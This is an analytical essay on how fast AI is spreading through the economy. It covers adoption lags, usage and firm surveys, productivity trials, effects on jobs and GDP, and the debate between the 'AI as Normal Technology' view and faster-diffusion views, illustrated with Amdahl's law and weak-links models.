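Karpathy revised part of this within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Willison, 2026). By March he had not written a line of code himself in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*). He joined Anthropic in May (凤凰网, 2026, *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人*),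 which gives him a financial interest in the subject, though he had changed his mind before he took the job.

Most recently, in the October 2026 post, he argued that AI's abilities are very uneven. He estimates that about 20 million people use the best commercial models for technical work and have seen an agent finish a complex project from a single instruction. Many managers and other professionals who mostly deal with people still find AI of little use, and he doesn't think they are being foolish. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, another Chinese report, gives his explanation that good advice and good writing have no automatic tests like those that let models practise on programs and proofs. He adds that companies earn more from software than from casual conversation, so they put more effort into software.

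Karpathy's change of mind is only weak evidence against the march of nines. He was wrong about the speed of progress in coding, where automatic tests supply some of the reliability, and the rule doesn't set a time for each nine. The evidence against it would be stronger if agents had become just as dependable in work that nobody can check quickly.

The translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how far AI coding has come. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's product.

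That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer would need more than 1,000 hours to read all the code, so confidence in it has to come mostly from testing. A translation is well suited to testing because the new program only has to behave the same way as the old one. Someone who asks an agent for an entirely new program must first work out how it should behave.

Checking the work of AI agents is already a constraint at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which reduces how much they have to read but makes them depend on the tools as well.

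### Cost of errors, checking, hardware and approval

| Case | Cost of an error | Checking the output | New hardware | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque reader | A wrong amount, which a bank can correct | Easy | Scanners | No special approval |
| Signature checker | Fraud, or an honest customer turned away | Hard at the till | Signing pads | No special approval |
| Driverless taxis | Injury or death | Slow, over millions of miles | Cars and sensors | State permits |
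| Radiology software | A missed disease | A radiologist can look at the same scan | Little | Regulators clear each product |
| Epic's sepsis model | A missed case or a false alarm | Needs a study | None | None before release |
| ChatGPT | Usually small | Varies with the question | None for the user | None before release |
| Coding agents | Small in a trial app, large in a bank | Often automatic | None for the user | None in most software |

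Driverless cars rate poorly in every column and took longest. Chatbots and coding agents rate well in most columns and spread fastest. Because there are only seven cases and the four causes tend to occur together, nobody can work out how much each cause contributed.

The sepsis model is the most informative exception. Its errors were serious and hard to check, but it still spread because hospitals already had the software and no regulator had to approve it first. Serious errors seem to slow adoption only when someone can see them and has to answer for them. Everyone can see a crash, but a hospital would not notice that the model gave no alert for two-thirds of sepsis cases unless it checked.

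Years of clearance and trials delayed some useful radiology products, but they also gave buyers evidence that Epic's customers didn't have.

### The lags

These cases were chosen because they are well known, well documented or both, so they can't show the average lag for AI research as a whole. As in the histories of older technologies, most failures are missing, and the one included here, the signature checker, has no lag to count. The average also depends on the start dates chosen. The lags in the table for cheques, driverless taxis, ChatGPT and coding agents average 7.4 years, but the average rises to 12 years if the history of self-driving starts with the 1986 truck instead of the 2005 race.

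| Case | Start | End | Lag | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque reading | 1989, postal-code digits | June 1996, in US banks | 7 years | Separating digits and meeting the banks' error limit |
| Signature checking | 1993, working system | Never in use | None | Banks chose PIN codes |
| Driverless taxis, first public service | October 2005, desert race | October 2020, near Phoenix | 15 years | Rare situations, costly errors, sensors and permits |
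| Driverless taxis, half a million rides a week | October 2005, desert race | November 2026 | 21 years | The same, plus building the fleet and opening city by city |
| AI as an aid to radiologists | 2016, Hinton's prediction | 2024, 48% of those surveyed in Europe | 8 years | Clearance, trials and products that each cover few conditions |
| AI in place of radiologists | 2016, Hinton's prediction | Not yet | 10 years so far | The rest of the job, and legal responsibility |
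| Epic's sepsis model | 2013–2015, patient records | By June 2021, in hundreds of hospitals | At most 8 years | Little, since outside testing came afterwards |
| Transformer to ChatGPT | June 2017, paper | November 2022, release | 5.4 years | Larger models and training on people's ratings |
| Transformer to a billion users | June 2017, paper | By October 2026 | About 9 years | Four of the nine years came after ChatGPT's release |
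| Coding agents | October 2023, 2% on SWE-bench | December 2025, Karpathy's threshold | 2.2 years | Staying on course through long tasks |

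## How much AI is used now and what it changes

Coding agents spread quickly, but programmers are a small part of the workforce. In August 2026, American workers as a whole spent about 5% of their working hours using generative AI. Economists still disagree about whether it has raised national productivity.

### How many people use AI at work, and for how long

The 5% comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a repeated online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August, 60.8% of respondents used generative AI for some purpose, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work. Workers used it for 5.3% of all work hours, including the hours of those who never use it.

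Workers report how many days they used AI in the past week and roughly how long they actively used it on those days. The answers come in wide brackets, so the economists calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and take the midpoint, according to FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Someone who used AI on three days, for 15 minutes to an hour each day, used it for between 45 minutes and 3 hours. The midpoint is just under 2 hours, or nearly 5% of a 40-hour week. In late 2024 the range for all workers was 1.6–6.6% of work hours, so the exact level is uncertain.

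*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) and TechInformed report earlier results from the survey. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives the share of hours workers say they save. Todd gives the 5.7% figure for late 2025, which appears to come from the same series.

| Survey | Workers using AI for work | Work hours spent using it | Work hours saved |
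|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | – | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Late 2025 | 40.7% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| January–February 2026 | 43% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

It is too early to tell whether the fall since May means anything. Savings also dipped slightly in the summer of 2025, and the economists don't adjust that series for the time of year. The surveys average about 4,500 respondents, so the fall may also be partly due to chance.

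The fall makes a large difference to long-run projections. The 5.7% had exceeded the LEAP panel's typical forecast of 4%, but the panel's median expert expects use to reach 18% of US work hours in 2030. If use keeps growing at its average rate from late 2024 to May 2026, it will reach about 23% by the end of 2030. Measuring growth up to August instead gives only 10%, the same figure the median member of the public gave Murphy and colleagues.

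Hours of active use may also become a worse measure as agents improve. An employee who spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works for six hours would report ten minutes of use.

Workers differ widely in how much they use AI and how much time it saves them. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer survey of 20,275 American workers, in which 45% used AI for work at least once a month and another 10% had tried it only once or twice. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved. In information and technology, 74% of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 26% in health care. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so heavy computer users may be overrepresented.

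Occupation explains only part of the difference in AI use, and two people with the same job may use it very differently. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes current use as "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of the research, published under the same title, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

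Other surveys give different totals because they ask different questions. Gallup found in February 2026 that 50% of employees used AI in their work but only 13% used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). Pew's figure is 21% (The Next Web, 2026). Pew asks how much of a person's work is done with AI, which excludes some people who have only tried it.

Frequent use has grown faster than the number of users. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Ipsos (2026) conducted the "August" poll in mid-July, so the rise took only about four months. These figures include use at home, so they don't contradict the flatter figures for work. The next poll, in October, won't show whether the growth has continued, because the highest answer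 on its questionnaire was "5 or more days" (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses. The Bureau first asked about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). The Bureau then broadened the question to include AI use in any business function, which raised the share to about 18%.

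Use has grown since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 17–20% from December to early May. By early October it was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Another change of wording could now disrupt the series. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that since October 19, following an executive order, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

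Most businesses are very small, so a count of firms understates how many people work where AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that these firms had 32% of employees. A firm counts as a user even if only one department has the software, so the share of employees who used AI may have been much lower than 32%.

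| Source | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, average of six surveys to October 2026 | The same, with 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment records that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Executives in four countries, published February 2026 | Firms that actively use AI | 69% |
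| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains much of the difference. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and over a third worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, has data on actual purchases, but only by its own customers. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) therefore overgeneralises when it treats Ramp's figure as the share of all businesses that pay for AI.

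*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

### Usage records and revenue

AI companies have better records of use than any survey, but those records cover only their own products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and outside economists including Deming, reported 700 million weekly users in July 2025. About 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, so a count of users would greatly overstate how far ChatGPT had spread into jobs.

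Conversation records can also mislead about which jobs people use AI for. Bick and colleagues found that researchers who classify conversations tend to assign too many to generic activities shared by many occupations. A request to improve a paragraph, for example, might come from a lawyer, a nurse or a student.

Todd puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue for July at $100 billion a year, which shows that customers value AI enough to pay for it. Revenue can rise quickly when existing customers use AI more, even if the number of firms using it stays the same. But prices for a given level of ability have been falling, so use can grow much faster than revenue. Revenue totals also depend on whether a company counts the full value of sales through partners or only its own share.

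Companies are investing far ahead of current use. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, more than eight times the two companies' revenue. Other customers use those data centres too, but much of the spending is for demand that companies expect later.

### How much paid work AI can do

Low use may partly reflect what AI can't yet do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, and took the freelancers an average of nearly 29 hours each. The AI gets the same instructions and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

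The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So until very recently, businesses were mostly right not to use AI for such projects.

Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $100. A client who tries AI first pays $120 for the attempt and the check, plus the freelancer's $600 if the AI fails.

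| AI's success rate | Expected cost of trying AI first | Cost of hiring a freelancer straight away |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $705 | $600 |
| 21% | $594 | $600 |
| 41.3% | $472 | $600 |

With these invented prices, trying AI first saves money once its success rate passes 20%. If checking cost $250, the success rate would have to pass 45%, which even the newest model does not reach. The cost of checking can therefore determine whether a large improvement in AI changes what a client does.

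The index also leaves out projects that require talking with the client, such as tutoring. Its projects come with complete instructions, which most employees don't have, so 41.3% of these projects does not mean 41.3% of remote jobs.

### Trials of workers with and without AI

Most people who use AI at work still do part of each task themselves. Researchers measure how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't.

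| Study | Sample and task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, *Generative AI at Work* | 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems resolved per hour |
| GitHub Copilot trials at three companies | Nearly 5,000 software developers in their normal jobs | 26% more code changes submitted per week |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers, 246 tasks in projects they knew well | 19% more time per task |
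| METR, late 2025 to early 2026 | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones |

The customer-support company introduced its assistant in stages from late 2020, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The software suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to send them. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes the Copilot trials, in which junior developers also gained the most.

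METR's first trial is the best-known evidence that AI can slow people down. Developers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them slower. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

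When METR repeated the trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought its estimates of how much AI helped were too low. The confidence intervals for both estimates also included no effect.

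METR's later pilot with Fable 5 found a 1.8-fold speed-up, which suggests that the 19% slowdown no longer describes what AI does for programmers. The customer-support result comes from an assistant two years older than ChatGPT, and companies can now let AI answer many customers without a human agent. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time they save.

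### GDP and productivity

Building data centres for AI has created demand in the US economy for concrete, chips and electricians, whether or not anyone finds the finished systems useful. Using AI may also let people produce more per hour.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated the effect of data-centre spending with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American GDP. The remaining quarter is about 0.3% of GDP, and the model gives the same figure for the total effect. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, Furman puts the gain at 0.6% of GDP and the fall in unemployment at 0.3 percentage points.

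In the model Furman uses in *What If?*, higher interest rates offset part of the boom by discouraging other investment, such as housing. He warns that the model tends to show small responses, so the true effect could be larger. If the boom ended and the share-price gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

None of this includes what people gain from using AI. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that he told a Chinese newspaper in July that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019.

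Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the productivity J-curve, is more optimistic. He thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Others dispute that figure. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article reprinted in The Nightly, gives an estimate of 1.9% for 2025, just below the long-run average.

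Even a real rise in productivity may have causes other than AI. For example, output per hour goes up when a firm runs its existing machines harder. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco try to remove this effect and the effect of new equipment. On their measure, productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve conclude that the recent improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

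### Jobs and wages

Very few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their workforce over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. These percentages are shares of firms, so they don't measure how many jobs each firm added or cut.

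Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

The clearest signs of an effect are among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to employment in less affected jobs. Pay rose for the young people who had these jobs, so Murphy and colleagues raise the possibility that fewer young people were looking for them. If employers had just needed fewer people, pay would have been more likely to fall.

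The best evidence on wages comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including software development, teaching and accounting. It ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. The records ended in 2024, before coding agents were in use.

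Announcements of layoffs are harder to interpret. The Next Web reports that technology companies had cut more than 96,000 jobs in 2026 by the spring. Even if all of these were in the United States, they would be about 0.06% of American employment. Meta and Microsoft gave AI investment as a reason for their cuts, but a company may cut staff to pay for data centres even if its AI can't do their work. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told 冯 that firms were using AI as an excuse after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

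### Why large gains on tasks add up to small national gains

In August, American workers spent 5.3 of every 100 working hours using AI, and said the same work would have taken 2.1 hours longer without it. By that estimate, AI made them about 1.4 times as fast on those tasks (5.3 hours instead of 7.4), but saved only about 2% of all working time.

If AI did those same tasks instantly, work that would take 102.1 hours without AI would take 94.7, so output per hour would be only about 8% higher than without AI. To get a larger gain, people would have to use AI for more of their work. If *q* is the share of work that AI assists, measured by how long it would take without AI, and *f* is how many times as fast that work becomes, total output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *q* + *q*/*f*).

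| Share of work that AI assists | 1.4 times as fast | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as in August 2026 | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 25% | 8% | 14% | 29% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 82% |

The actual productivity gain is probably below the 2% in the top left corner. SmartBrief cites an estimate by the survey's economists that productivity was 1.3% higher when workers were saving 1.6% of their hours. At the same ratio, the time saved in August would raise productivity by about 1.7%, more than three times Furman's rough figure of 0.5 points.

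Workers may be overestimating how much time AI saves them, as the developers in METR's study did. They may also spend the saved time on longer breaks, or finish a report sooner but then have to wait for a manager to review it. Where AI is common, employers seem to fill some of the saved time with more work. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 66% of respondents who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said their employer now expected more work, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people did.

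Losses at some firms may cancel gains at others. Furman said that perhaps 10% of firms had learned to use AI well and were gaining a lot. Most had barely started, and some had become less productive because they were paying people to experiment with it.

### What would change first

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) says that a technology with many uses usually becomes better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it widely, and only then do national productivity and employment change. AI's ability to complete paid projects, near-daily use of AI and AI revenue have already risen sharply. The share of firms using AI is rising more slowly, while the share of work hours spent using it has hardly changed since late 2025.

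If the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for were closing, the hours people spend using AI at work should rise next, or AI companies' revenue per customer if agents were doing most of the work unattended. Output and employment should then change in the industries that use AI most. There may be an early sign of this in the Census Bureau's survey, where at least 92% of firms reported no effect on their workforce in every sector except information, which includes software and publishing.

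AI's effect would probably show up last in national productivity, partly because productivity growth varies so much anyway. Furman's favoured forecast is for growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. If growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year, the uncertainty in an average over *n* years is 1/√*n* points. A one-point rise would then take about four years to be twice as large as the uncertainty, and a half-point rise would take about 16 years.

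## Whether AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies

National productivity figures may take a decade to show how fast AI is changing the economy. Until then, people who disagree about how fast AI will spread have to argue about what slowed the adoption of electric motors and computers, and whether a capable enough AI would face the same delays.

### The normal-technology thesis

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case for slow change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote it. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They argue that every stage from invention to diffusion has its own speed limit, and that a sudden advance in AI methods does little to raise the limits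 on the later stages.

Safety is one limit on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical method, with a few hand-picked inputs, and none used a transformer. They attribute this largely to the difficulty of testing a complicated model for every situation that might arise. But a simple model may predict such behaviour about as well as a complicated one, which would give buyers little reason to switch. They also cite Epic's sepsis model, but hospitals adopted it quickly and learned about its faults afterwards, so it is an awkward example of safety slowing adoption.

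Organisations also limit how fast AI can spread. Much of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads, and AI developers can't train a model on knowledge that nobody has written down. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data, so each may have to work out for itself how to use AI for its more complex work. Changes that need many organisations to act together can take far longer. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm caused by the delay is obvious.

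Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the most valuable work to keep shifting. When machines make a task cheap, people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, including deciding what an AI should produce and supervising it. Truck drivers, for example, also inspect the vehicle, secure the load and deal with paperwork, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over motorway driving long before the rest of the job.

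They answered common misreadings that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't predict that AI will stop improving, so a disappointing new model doesn't support their view, and a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" wouldn't count against it. This makes the thesis hard to test with the benchmarks and forecasts people usually argue about. They admit that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

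In the same newsletter, they complain that people confuse access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, so one product change removed much of the delay. Such changes are much easier to make in a chatbot than in a hospital. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

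### Common ground, and what 2026 did to it

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the next decade. It defines strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, while being faster and cheaper.

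So the two groups disagree more about how strong AGI could be built than about what it would do. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to build it by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no laboratory can build it alone, because such a system would have to learn from long use in the outside world, which would limit how fast it could learn. If they are right, diffusion is part of the timeline for reaching human-level AI.

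The statement also contains predictions, some of which have proved wrong. Both groups thought that, before strong AGI, AI would not work alone for long periods and would speed up research only moderately. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By autumn 2026, METR had estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and AI was settling open mathematical questions. People chose many of those questions, so there is some room to argue about whether AI was working independently, but both groups clearly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

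In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues followed up the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by examining Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither it nor the code, so nobody could tell how much the agents had copied. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck. In another post that month, they again argued that rapid and widespread job losses were unlikely, because firms still had to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators.

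Their forecast about society has held up better than the joint forecast about AI's abilities. Both groups expected people to still be doing most of the work in early 2029, and as of late 2026, people still do most of it.

### Slow uptake as missing ability

Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors. An AI that could do a whole job might need much less rearrangement, because it could take over an employee's email, files and software as they are. If it needed two old databases to be connected, it could write the code to connect them.

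The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly. Dwarkesh Patel doubts it too, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy at once, without anyone redesigning it for them. Patel thinks real AGI would have an even easier time, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but a firm that had tested one copy of a model could hire as many identical copies as it liked.

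In his view, current models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model for that. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist does many other small tasks that change from day to day. Nobody will pay for a separate training run for each, whereas a person learns them while working.

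The comparison with immigrants has limits. A foreign surgeon usually has to requalify before she can operate, however good she is. Employers also know what to do when a new human employee makes a mistake, and who is responsible. A thousand copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake on the same day, so a careful firm would test the model for longer than it would a person. More ability might shorten these delays but would not eliminate them.

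There is also direct evidence that adoption can lag even when AI is capable enough to be useful. According to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, start-ups adopt the company's coding agent many months before large firms do, though it is easy for anyone to set up. Both use the same model. The large firms' older and messier software may explain some of the difference, but much of it must come from their procedures. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the existence of the delay and Patel on its size, since it lasts months rather than decades.

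Patel's critics disagree with him about what learning on the job requires. The newsletter Interconnects calls it a systems problem, arguing that a model with well-organised access to everything it needs to know will adapt without any new way of learning. In an interview with Patel, Amodei argued similarly that a coding agent can learn a large program by reading it, because a model can take in about a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel replied that programmers are unusual in having so much of their work written down. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about knowledge that firms never record. If an agent can learn this knowledge by asking colleagues and watching how work gets done, the organisational limit they describe weakens too.

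One of their limits has already weakened in software development. The Knight essay pointed out that a social media company's recommendation system may need about a million lines of code besides the AI model. Claude could write that much in less than three weeks at the rate it translated Bun. Designing a new system is harder than translating one, but typing out the code is no longer much of an obstacle.

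### Fast, but not instant

Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology but still take years. In February 2026, he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that its spread would likely be "extremely fast, but not instant". When a large company buys a coding agent, he said, lawyers and security staff have to approve it. Executives have to agree that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain it to managers two levels below them, and then work out how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

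He had a hunch, with about 50% confidence, that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or at most five, so the revenue would arrive between 2028 and 2034.

Amodei's spending plans are better evidence of what he believes than his predictions are. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But a company has to order computing power a year or two ahead, and Amodei said that if he bought enough for $1 trillion and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He planned to buy less, which suggests he wasn't sure that customers would adopt powerful AI immediately.

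Anthropic's revenue has so far kept up with tenfold annual growth. At that rate, it would have risen from $10 billion to about $56 billion in nine months, and by September the company was earning about $65 billion a year. Patel had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic were well on their way to that level by mid-2026. Uptake rose along with ability, which fits both Patel's argument and Amodei's. It counts less against Narayanan and Kapoor's view than it might seem to, because a few heavy users can account for a lot of revenue while most firms change little.

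### A ten-year lag with four fast years

Suppose a medical breakthrough normally takes ten years to reach patients, with four years spent on designing the drug and analysing data, and six on trials, manufacturing and approval. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, it would take 0.4 years, and the whole process would take 6.4. Even if AI did the first part instantly, patients would still wait six years.

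In general, if AI makes a share *s* of a process *k* times as fast, the time left is the original time multiplied by (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For a process that used to take ten years:

| Years that AI speeds up | Time left at ten times the speed | Time left at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
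| 9.5 | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |

Moving down the table shortens the delay much more than moving across it, until nearly every stage is fast. It is therefore often more useful to ask how many of the six slow years are unavoidable than how clever AI will become.

Some delays could be shortened. A drug that waits a year for a reviewer would get through sooner if the regulator hired more reviewers or gave them AI. But a trial to find out whether patients are still well after three years has to run for three years. Amodei's own example of delay is the COVID-19 vaccine, which took a year and a half to reach everyone despite the emergency. He adds that polio still has not disappeared after 50 years of vaccination.

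The length of a lag also doesn't determine how many inventions pass through it. If AI multiplied the number of promising drugs tenfold from 2027, and each still took 6.4 years to reach patients, patients would notice little until 2033. The lack of visible benefits in 2032 would not show that AI had done nothing for medicine. After 2033, new drugs would arrive ten times as often, provided that hospitals could run ten times as many trials.

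### Weak links in the economy

The economist Charles Jones thinks the whole economy works somewhat like the drug example. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate, and Jones calls tasks like this weak links because they limit the output of everything that depends on them.

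Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into a formula. Total output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on that the economy produces of each task, and on a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. They assume that σ is below 1. If it is one half, and all tasks matter equally, the formula becomes

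1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + 1/*Y*₃ + …

With ten tasks at 10 units each, 1/*Y* is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so total output is 1. If machines raise four of the tasks to 100 units, 1/*Y* falls to (6 × 0.1) + (4 × 0.01) = 0.64, and output rises to 1.56. This is the same 0.64 that turned ten years into 6.4, because the tasks add up in the same way as the stages of a lag.

An economy can ease the limits set by weak links by moving workers between tasks, an option that drug development lacks. If the workers who used to do the four automated tasks move to the other six, each of those rises from 10 units to about 16.7. Then 1/*Y* is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, and output reaches 2.5. Jones and Tonetti's model allows workers and machines to move like this. Weak links still limit output, since even with unlimited machine output on the four tasks, total output would stop at about 2.8.

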